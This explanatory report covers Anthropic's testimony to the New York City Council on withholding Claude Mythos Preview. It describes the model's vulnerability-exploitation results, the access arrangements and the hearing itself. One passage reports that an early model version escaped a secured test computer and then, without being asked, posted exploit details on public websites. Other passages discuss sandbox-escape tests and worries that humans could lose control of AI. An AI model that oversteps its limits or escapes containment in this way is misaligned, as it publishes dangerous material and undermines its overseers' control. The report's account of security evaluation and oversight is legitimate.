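# Anthropic's testimony to the New York City Council on withholding Claude Mythos Preview

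## What is Mythos Preview, and what does it mean to withhold a model?

On 5 October 2026, Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic, told a New York City Council hearing that the company had kept one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it could exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had announced the model six months earlier and given it only to organisations it chose. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, listed Graham as Anthropic's witness alongside representatives of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Former employees of the AI companies also gave evidence that day, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (ABC News, 2026). The hearing, titled "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence", took place at City Hall. It lasted just over ten hours and included 106 speakers,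 according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an archive maintained by the civic-technology group BetaNYC.

Former OpenAI research executives founded Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. The company sells access to a family of AI models called Claude. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and computer code and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the label is temporary. Mythos Preview was a frontier model in April 2026, but by October Anthropic was offering vetted users a successor, Mythos 5.1. "Mythos-class" covers Mythos Preview and the later models of the same line.

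Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy (a model's capacity to act for long stretches without human direction). "Red team" is an older military and security term for people who play the attacker to find their own side's weaknesses.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model rather than a purpose-built hacking tool. On the programme page *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to a broader skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its flaws. If that is right, a developer cannot easily leave out the dangerous ability and keep the rest, because both come from being good at programming.

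### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what its owners do not allow. A clinic's booking app, for example, might contain a small coding mistake that has gone unnoticed for years and, in one rare situation, shows a patient somebody else's medical record. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A misplaced button, for instance, annoys people but doesn't give anyone unauthorized access.

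The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company that maintains the app does not know about it and therefore has not written a fix.

Someone who finds the mistake can't necessarily use it to pull records out of the clinic at will. They may only be able to show that the app misbehaves, which security researchers call a proof of concept. An exploit is a working way to use the vulnerability. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on the Frontier Red Team's blog, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that a proof of concept shows that a bug is real and reachable, but leaves open whether an attacker could do any harm with it. This distinction bears directly on Graham's claim. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but Cheng and colleagues were most worried that it could also turn flaws into the components of an attack and join those components into a complete one. They name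 this ability as one of the primary reasons for avoiding a general release.

An honest finder tells the app's maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have had time to act, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maintainers check that the report is correct, write a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability) and publish it. The clinic remains exposed until it installs the new version.

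That last stretch, between publication and installation, is dangerous because publishing a fix also reveals that there was a flaw. When Anthropic gave Mythos a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system, the model produced a working exploit in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some machines hardly get updates at all. An online commenter quoted by InfoQ said that hundreds of millions of embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, will run vulnerable software "essentially forever". Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, listed installing security updates regularly first among the basics it urged on organisations.

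One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found went through the whole sequence largely in public. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for being exceptionally hard to break into, and many firewalls run on it. For 27 years, its code contained a flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers, who published a patch. Anthropic then described the flaw publicly on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the model. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison looked for the fix. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he reported finding a matching entry dated 25 March in OpenBSD's own list of corrections and tracing the change to code about 27 years old. Willison inferred the match, but the description,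 the date and the age of the code all fit, and anyone can repeat the check.

The maintainers released their patch thirteen days before Anthropic said anything. For flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string of characters computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document is published, anyone can confirm that it is the same one the company held in April. Anthropic promised to publish the details after a fix was in place.

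### One ability, two uses

The clinic's software maintainer and a thief who wants the clinic's records both start by looking for the mistake. Even writing exploits has honest uses. Developers can use a working exploit to settle whether a flaw is serious, and companies routinely pay for penetration tests, in which specialists simulate an attack to learn how a real one would go.

In a demonstration for the US congressman Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and repaired the same flaw. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reports this closed meeting second-hand, drawing on an interview that Garbarino gave to Punchbowl News. The demonstration illustrates the model's use in both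 attack and defence, but it does not measure what the model could do to a well-defended bank.

Once a flaw is discovered, the thief needs only one clinic that has not updated its software. To prevent the theft, the maintainers must confirm the report and write a patch that breaks nothing else, and every clinic must then install it. Finding flaws faster does little for defenders if these later steps stay slow. Two months after the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching all the flaws that Mythos-class models could find. If everyone received such a model on the same day, attackers could plausibly act first, which is the basic argument for giving defenders earlier access.

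It is also hard to block only the bad uses. A request to look for security flaws in a piece of code reads much the same whether it comes from the code's maintainer or a thief. A developer can use automatic filters to block or divert requests that look risky, or vet people before giving them access. Filters strict enough to stop thieves will also stop some maintainers. Vetting avoids that, but it excludes everyone who has not been vetted, including the clinic.

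### From internal use to open weights

Developers can withhold a model, release it, or choose something in between. Four arrangements cover most of the range. Each gives more people access than the one before and leaves the developer with less control.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Every use of the model |
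| Restricted access | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Who gets in, for what purposes, and whether they stay |
| General release | Any customer | Filters, monitoring, and the power to switch the model off |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing once copies are in circulation |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Under the first three arrangements, they stay on computers that the developer or its cloud suppliers run, and customers send requests and get answers. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, remove its filters and keep it indefinitely.

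A developer can release a model generally and still restrict access to some of its capabilities, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for all customers. It also released the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 to a small, vetted group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 passes riskier requests, including some about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Axios reported that Anthropic admitted this would also divert some legitimate security work.

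Days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either version. The company complied by disabling both for every customer, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have cut off access to the models.

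Internal use carries risks too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests, abilities and risks, dates the first widespread use by the company's staff to 24 February 2026. Before that, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. It had never done this for an earlier model. Outside testers, including government organisations, also received the model for evaluation.

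Access to Mythos Preview was restricted from 7 April. Roughly 50 organisations could use it at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic called the arrangement a "gated research preview".

Withholding Mythos Preview meant that Anthropic let only a chosen group use it and held back the details of flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The model itself was not a secret, although some accounts of the decision leave that impression. Anthropic announced it by name, named its main partners and published a price for participants of $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they send in and $125 per million they get back. On the same day it published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model that it was not making generally available. The decision still limited public knowledge, because people outside the group could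 read about the model at length but could not try it, and for most of the results they had to rely on Anthropic or the few outside bodies with access.

The decision was also narrower than "withholding" might imply, since it applied to one model and not the whole line. Anthropic wrote in April that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but said in the same sentence that its eventual goal was to let its users deploy Mythos-class models at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Fable 5, a filtered Mythos-class model, came out nine weeks later, and any paying customer had been able to use it for most of the summer by the time Graham spoke to the Council.

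### Main dates in 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, with no plan for a general release of the model.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to all customers and Mythos 5 to a small vetted group.
- 12 June: The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone.
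- 1 July: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return.
- 5 October: Graham testifies to the New York City Council.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens a wider programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access and Mythos 5.1 among its models.

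## What did Logan Graham tell the New York City Council?

In October, Graham told the Council under oath that Anthropic had withheld a model because it could exploit software vulnerabilities. The company had been telling the public much the same thing since April. The legislators were weighing whether AI companies should continue to make such decisions alone. Anthropic had at first declined to send anyone to the Council.

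### From a letter to a subpoena

Julie Menin, the Speaker of the City Council, wrote to the heads of five AI companies between 15 and 17 September, asking them to take part in a hearing on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Meta agreed and promised to send a senior leader, while Google and Anthropic declined by the Council's deadline, Friday 25 September. Menin then authorised subpoenas, legal orders to appear and testify, for every company except Meta. The Council planned to start serving them at nine on Monday morning.

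On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear. Anthropic confirmed late that night, hours before the Council was due to serve its subpoena. SpaceXAI, formed when Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with his AI firm xAI, had not answered, and Menin subpoenaed it on Monday 28 September.

Anthropic had volunteered the news about Mythos Preview in April, but it agreed to take the Council's questions only when the alternative was a legal order. That is a reason not to treat Graham's appearance as a sign of the company's openness, though it doesn't make his evidence less reliable.

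Menin and a Council attorney, Nwamaka Ejebe, described the scope of the investigation in a letter that CNBC obtained and Stan quotes. They wanted to know whether "fast-emerging risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability", privacy, consumers and businesses called for immediate legislation. Cybersecurity was near the top of that list because, as Chen noted on the morning of the hearing, AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, including those of several federal agencies.

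### The Committee of the Whole

Most Council hearings take place before a committee that handles one subject, such as the Committee on Technology. A Committee of the Whole consists of all 51 members, so any of them can question a witness. The Council rarely uses this format. The committee can hear evidence and discuss bills, but passing a bill takes a separate vote.

According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the city called the hearing the first of its kind in the nation and the world. A week earlier, the New York City Council had made a narrower claim, announcing the first public testimony under oath from the companies "since recent incident reports". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because legislators had already questioned the industry in public when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in 2023.

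A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters can be prosecuted for perjury. This gives some weight to statements about facts the witness knows, such as whether Anthropic withheld a model and what its testers saw the model do. It gives much less weight to a forecast, because a witness who sincerely believes that a general release would have caused serious harm doesn't commit perjury by being wrong. An oath also doesn't make a company's own tests independent.

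### Graham and his statement

Menin had written to the heads of the companies, but the companies sent other people. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Meta sent Shane Cahill, its director of AI policy and legislation. Google's witness, Alice Friend, also worked on policy. According to the list that Menin's office gave Chen, Graham was the only company witness who didn't. As head of the Frontier Red Team, he could speak about Mythos Preview from more direct experience than a policy director could, but he was also a senior employee describing a decision that reflected well on his employer.

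The word "exploit" in Graham's statement points to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's researchers had already named that ability as one of the primary reasons for withholding it. No other Anthropic model fits the description as well. Mythos 5 also went only to vetted users, but ordinary customers could use the same underlying model as Fable 5. Readers can therefore identify the model from Anthropic's own documents, whether or not a witness named it at the hearing.

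BetaNYC publishes a clean transcript of the hearing and an unedited one, with a timestamp for each of 830 speaker turns, and advises people to check the video before quoting. Its archive also includes 45 files of documents that were before the Council. BetaNYC's executive director, Noel Hidalgo, also testified that day.

### What was new since April

Very little in Graham's statement was new, because Anthropic had published the outline of it in its April announcement, six months earlier.

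The oath was new, and so was the chance for elected officials to ask questions the company had not chosen. In a system card, the developer decides which questions to answer. At a hearing, a legislator can ask what level of danger would have been acceptable, or who inside the company could have overruled the decision. The testimony also put on public record that Anthropic, through the head of its testing team, accepted that a model could be too dangerous for general release. Legislators can hold the company to that position when it argues about later models.

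Graham's statement leaves out that Fable 5 was on sale and that outside organisations were using Mythos Preview itself. Someone who heard only the statement might suppose that no one outside Anthropic could use the model and that the public could use nothing like it. Neither omitted fact contradicts Graham, but both change what a council member should infer from the statement.

### Menin's request for a number

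Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". This was a fair question for Graham in particular, because a company that withholds one model and releases another has decided that some level of danger is too high, and the public has an interest in knowing roughly what that level is.

The exchanges that drew attention were with OpenAI and Meta. Dwyer told Menin "I don't know", ABC News reported, and added that whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% made no difference because none of those levels was remotely acceptable. Dwyer said companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control them. Menin called this answer "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that the commitment to safety was what mattered.

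Cahill's answer for Meta was less detailed. BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* reports that Cahill did not have "the precise quantifiable framework" to hand. Menin said the inability to put a figure on such serious risks was "troubling at best".

Menin was asking for a number that probably does not exist. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one, so any percentage would have been a personal judgement. Dwyer's reply at least contained a demanding rule. But an outsider can't tell whether a company is following a rule like that without knowing what counts as an extremely strong case and who decides that someone has made it. "Flippant" seems to me too harsh for the rule, but about right for the suggestion that a commitment could replace evidence.

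Graham's subject, a model's ability to exploit software flaws, is easier to measure than the risk of a world-ending catastrophe. Testers can give a model a set of known flaws, count how often it produces a working exploit, and compare the result with an older model's. Estimating the harm of a general release from those counts requires further assumptions about who would use the model and how quickly defenders would patch.

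Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, a watchdog over city government, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against if the Council put it in place, and why. The New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026) explains that the rule companies most want to avoid may be the one lawmakers should pursue. The question is clever, but a company might resist a rule because it would be costly and useless as easily as because it would work.

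Williams also described a conversation with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. He linked it to instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A chatbot's remarks about this are weak evidence of what it would do. In his written statement, which is more relevant to Graham's, Williams wanted government to limit exposure to AI "until it has been shown to be safe". Anthropic released its models by default and held one back after finding a danger. Under Williams's principle, withholding would be the default, and a developer would have to make the case that a model was safe before releasing it.

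### The former employees

Menin's witness list included three former employees of the companies, Jacob Coxon from Anthropic, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI. According to ABC News, the former employees described a reckless culture in which the biggest companies were racing to build technology they did not know how to control.

Coxon was the best known of them. He had quit Anthropic only in September and, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), came at Menin's request. He was a little-known engineer until he announced his departure in a series of social media posts. ABC News reports that days later, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

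Coxon told the Council that the companies worked like startups, moving fast and fixing things afterwards, which he said was tolerable for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and he thought human extinction could follow. Menin had wanted a figure, and this was much closer to one than anything Dwyer or Cahill offered. But Coxon's judgement had no published calculation behind it, and council members could check it no better than they could check a company's reassurance.

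Coxon's picture of recklessness and Graham's example of restraint can both be accurate, because they concern different dangers. Keeping a model from general release stops strangers from using it to attack other people's software. It does nothing directly about the danger Coxon described, in which the people who build AI systems lose control of them, because the developer still trains and runs the model. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company told the public about it. Evidence that a company is careful about its customers therefore doesn't settle whether it is reckless in its own research.

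The dispute over Dwyer's answer involves the same difference, since Dwyer's rule was about which models a company should train and Graham's statement was about which models it should release. Anyone who shares Coxon's fear will think the release decision comes late in the process.

Kokotajlo responded to the common argument that if American companies hold back, China will go ahead. He said the United States should stop its own companies from doing something "that risks our lives", even if China later did the same. Those who make the China argument could answer that the danger arrives either way and the country that waited has lost its lead. This objection is weaker in the limited case that Graham described, because delaying general release can help even if a rival later catches up, provided that defenders repair enough software in the meantime.

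### How the evidence went down

The company representatives told the Council that AI was already improving people's daily lives and that safety was their overriding concern. According to ABC News, they were open to some of the Council's proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that advanced AI needed regulation.

Some of the local press were unpersuaded. McDonough (2026) titled her article *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*. Edwards (2026), in *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, accused the executives of bringing up diseases to evade questions about safety. Dwyer had spoken of AI helping scientists to develop cancer treatments. That benefit may well be real, but it doesn't answer a question about the worst case.

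Council Member Carl Wilson, who was sponsoring one of the bills, said, "We cannot wait for Washington to act." President Trump had recently called fears about AI a "hoax" and had signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps. For members who thought like Wilson, Graham's testimony could support either side, because Anthropic had acted cautiously without a law but its decision did not oblige any other company to do the same.

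### SpaceXAI's later appearance

SpaceXAI sent nobody on 5 October. A spokesperson for Menin told Chen that the company had by then responded to its subpoena but was unlikely to send a representative. The Council asked the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena. *This week in NYC’s #CivicTech* (Langston, 2026) reports that the company then agreed to testify.

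SpaceXAI's hearing took place on 16 October before the Committee on Technology. Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, testified that only three of about 200 technical staff had worked on safety training while he was there. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, senior manager of global government affairs, testified for the company. According to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, Castillo Madrid denied under oath knowing about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin showed that Grok would produce a sexualised image of her within seconds, and Castillo Madrid said that the safety team could look into it. Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable".

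A subpoena can force a company to send a witness, but putting that witness under oath does little good if they don't know the answers. Anthropic had at least sent Logan Graham, whose job was to know what its models could do.

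## How good was Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws?

Graham's sworn claim rests on tests that the Frontier Red Team ran in the weeks before the April announcement. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), with Graham among the contributors, published the results on launch day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that the model could find and then exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the researchers withheld most of the details, which they acknowledged made some of their claims difficult to verify.

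### How much help the model had

For most searches, a researcher loaded a program and its source code onto a computer cut off from the internet and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model then worked alone, reading the code, running the program to test for suspected flaws, and finishing with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. The researchers ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out reports that were correct but unimportant.

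Carlini and colleagues call a discovery autonomous if nobody stepped in after the opening request. People still chose the target, supplied the code and paid for hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Some of the most alarming results took more human help. For several browsers, the model independently found flaws and combined them into part of an attack. The researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. One of these collaborations produced a web page that could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system.

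Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this or how often it failed, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that a user would not need to be a security expert.

The researchers preferred zero-days to published test sets because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has described. They had reason to worry about memorisation, because when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, it referred in a few cases to other people's published walkthroughs.

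They also concentrated on memory errors, which let a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. Automatic tools can confirm these errors almost perfectly, so false alarms were rare. Logic flaws, such as a login page that runs exactly as written but lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm because no tool reliably flags them. Carlini and colleagues report that the model was good at finding logic flaws too, but the evidence for this is weaker.

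### The Firefox figures

The starkest comparison in the April report involves Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model until then, turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. These results are in Carlini and colleagues' report, and the system card describes how the test was designed.

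There, Anthropic describes 250 trials. The researchers gave the model crashes from 50 categories, all of which Opus 4.6 had already discovered, and ran five trials starting from each category. An exploit earned full marks if it could read a secret and copy it somewhere else, which takes far more control than a web page should have. Partial control earned half marks. The April report doesn't say how many trials produced the 181 full exploits, but adding the 29 cases of partial control makes 210, or 84% of 250. *Firefox 147*, a page of third-party notes on the system card, lists the same overall success rate for Mythos Preview, against 15.2% for Opus 4.6. About 72% of the trials produced full exploits.

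The figures are accurate, but they measure something narrower than skill at breaking into Firefox. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws. The target was a stand-in for part of the browser, without its sandbox (a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer) or its other layers of defence. Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws.

Anthropic reran the test without those two flaws. Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of trials, but it reached full control in only 4.4%, or about 11 out of 250. Opus 4.6 made some progress in 7.6% and reached full control in essentially none. Most of Mythos Preview's 181 successes in the original test came from reliably recognising and using the two best openings. That reliability is very useful to an attacker, who needs only one opening, but it is poor evidence of how the model would fare against a browser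 with its defences on. Anthropic's separate claim that the model exploited every major browser bears on that question, but the company had published no details of those exploits.

Another internal test required the model to find the flaws as well. The researchers pointed each model once at about 7,000 places where data enters roughly a thousand open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). They graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two and a handful on the next two, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, but the model had only one try at each place, and an attacker can ignore the failures.

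The gap was smaller or had vanished on older public tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench set in each of ten attempts, so Cybench could no longer distinguish it from an even better model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions, it scored 0.83 against 0.67 for Opus 4.6, a solid improvement but much smaller than 181 against 2.

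### Old flaws, and some failures

Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in one of about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. That run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

FreeBSD, another operating system, had a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. It could give anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a particular file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit in several hours, with no help after the initial request. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. This comparison illustrates the difference between the two models more fairly than the Firefox totals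 do, though it is only one case.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many video services depend on. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the program, but the researchers did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it already had an ordinary user account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control. It also found a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems separate, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

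### Why exploits mattered more than discoveries

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was selling to anyone, was already good at finding flaws. Anthropic had written in March that the model was far better at finding and fixing them than at exploiting them. That imbalance favoured defenders, because a maintainer can often fix a flaw without ever seeing an exploit, while an attacker can't use the flaw until somebody builds one.

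Building a working exploit took scarce skill and a lot of time. Professional penetration testers told the researchers that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. If a model can do that work for any customer, many more attackers can make use of the flaws it finds. This is why Cheng and colleagues singled out the model's ability to build complete attacks.

The same skill makes the time between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked which looked exploitable. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more complicated exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

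During testing, a tester told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured Anthropic computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer could supposedly reach only a few online services. The model built an exploit that gave it broad internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites. It did not reach the separate system that held its weights.

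### What outside testers found

Anthropic chose, ran and scored most of the tests above. The public test sets available in April were too easy to measure the model's skill at writing exploits, but within six weeks university researchers produced two harder ones.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 patched flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, and the only other successes on the leaderboard were two cases by a model using a company's private tools. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, wrote that for one flaw Mythos Preview used an approach that Lee had once discussed with another specialist and dismissed as too complicated. ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview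 exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

These tests are more independent than Anthropic's own, but not completely, because Anthropic ran its models itself. The ExploitBench team then checked the results and transcripts. ExploitGym switched off some standard defences for its main comparison, so its counts are more useful for comparing models than for judging the danger to a well-maintained computer.

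The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising whole attacks, because a real attack combines many skills and a single challenge tests only one. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office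 computers along the way, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing's members received this stronger version in April. AISI's first results and some other early comparisons therefore understate the capabilities of the model those organisations were using.

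AISI's ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is defending the network, many common security tools are missing, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it was inside, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But performance was still rising when the model reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money could have gone further.

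AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. How far above is hard to measure, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tasks were too short to find its limit, and because AISI had only experts' guesses of how long a person would need for well over half of the full set.

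Other outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name in the system card, gave an early version a harder escape problem. The model could get out of a sandbox with known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date one. This is a single result, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence about how the model performs against well-maintained defences.

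### Was it also better at finding flaws?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The plausible range was three to thirteen months, and even three would be a substantial jump for one model. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

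Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. Recorded high and critical vulnerabilities for 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could greater spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running it. No public test was hard enough to separate the two explanations.

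One small case gives some support to the sceptical reading. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five findings, and the maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Curl is unusually well checked, so there may have been little left to find.

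The model's reports may also have been right more often, which is a more practical advantage. Being able to write exploits helps because the model can use them to check its own findings. The largest body of evidence on its accuracy is a review of the flaws it reported in open-source software.

On 22 May, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, the two most serious grades. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those by then.

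| Reviewers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a valid vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

The first two rows add up to Anthropic's headline figure of 1,587 valid reports, or 90.6%. That is impressive for an automated search through other people's code. But more than a third of the reports the model rated high or critical were less serious or not valid.

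Six independent security research firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic checked a small number of reports itself. The reports came from Anthropic's own pool through a process it designed, and the company did not say that it had drawn the sample at random. In April, Carlini and colleagues described sending the most severe findings to human reviewers first. If the reviewers were still working in that order, a smaller share of the remaining 4,450 reports could easily be confirmed. Anthropic nevertheless applied the sample's confirmation rate to all 6,202 reports and projected nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws, which is reasonable as a rough guess but not as a count.

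The sample is good evidence that most of the model's serious-looking reports described real flaws. It can't show how many flaws the model missed, because nobody knows how many there were. The reviewers also did not check a matching set of reports from Opus 4.6, so the 90.6% does not settle Epoch AI's question of whether the new model was better at discovery. Nor does the sample show whether the model could exploit the flaws, because a reviewer can confirm that a flaw is serious without anyone having exploited it.

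In an earlier check in April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the May review, reviewers lowered 31% of the 1,587 valid flaws to a severity below high. The two checks don't measure quite the same thing, but the April figure probably overstated how accurate the model's ratings were.

The maintainers' ratings were lower still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws about five months into the programme. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers may have some interest in playing down flaws in their own code, but they also know best how people use it and whether an attacker could reach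 the flaw.

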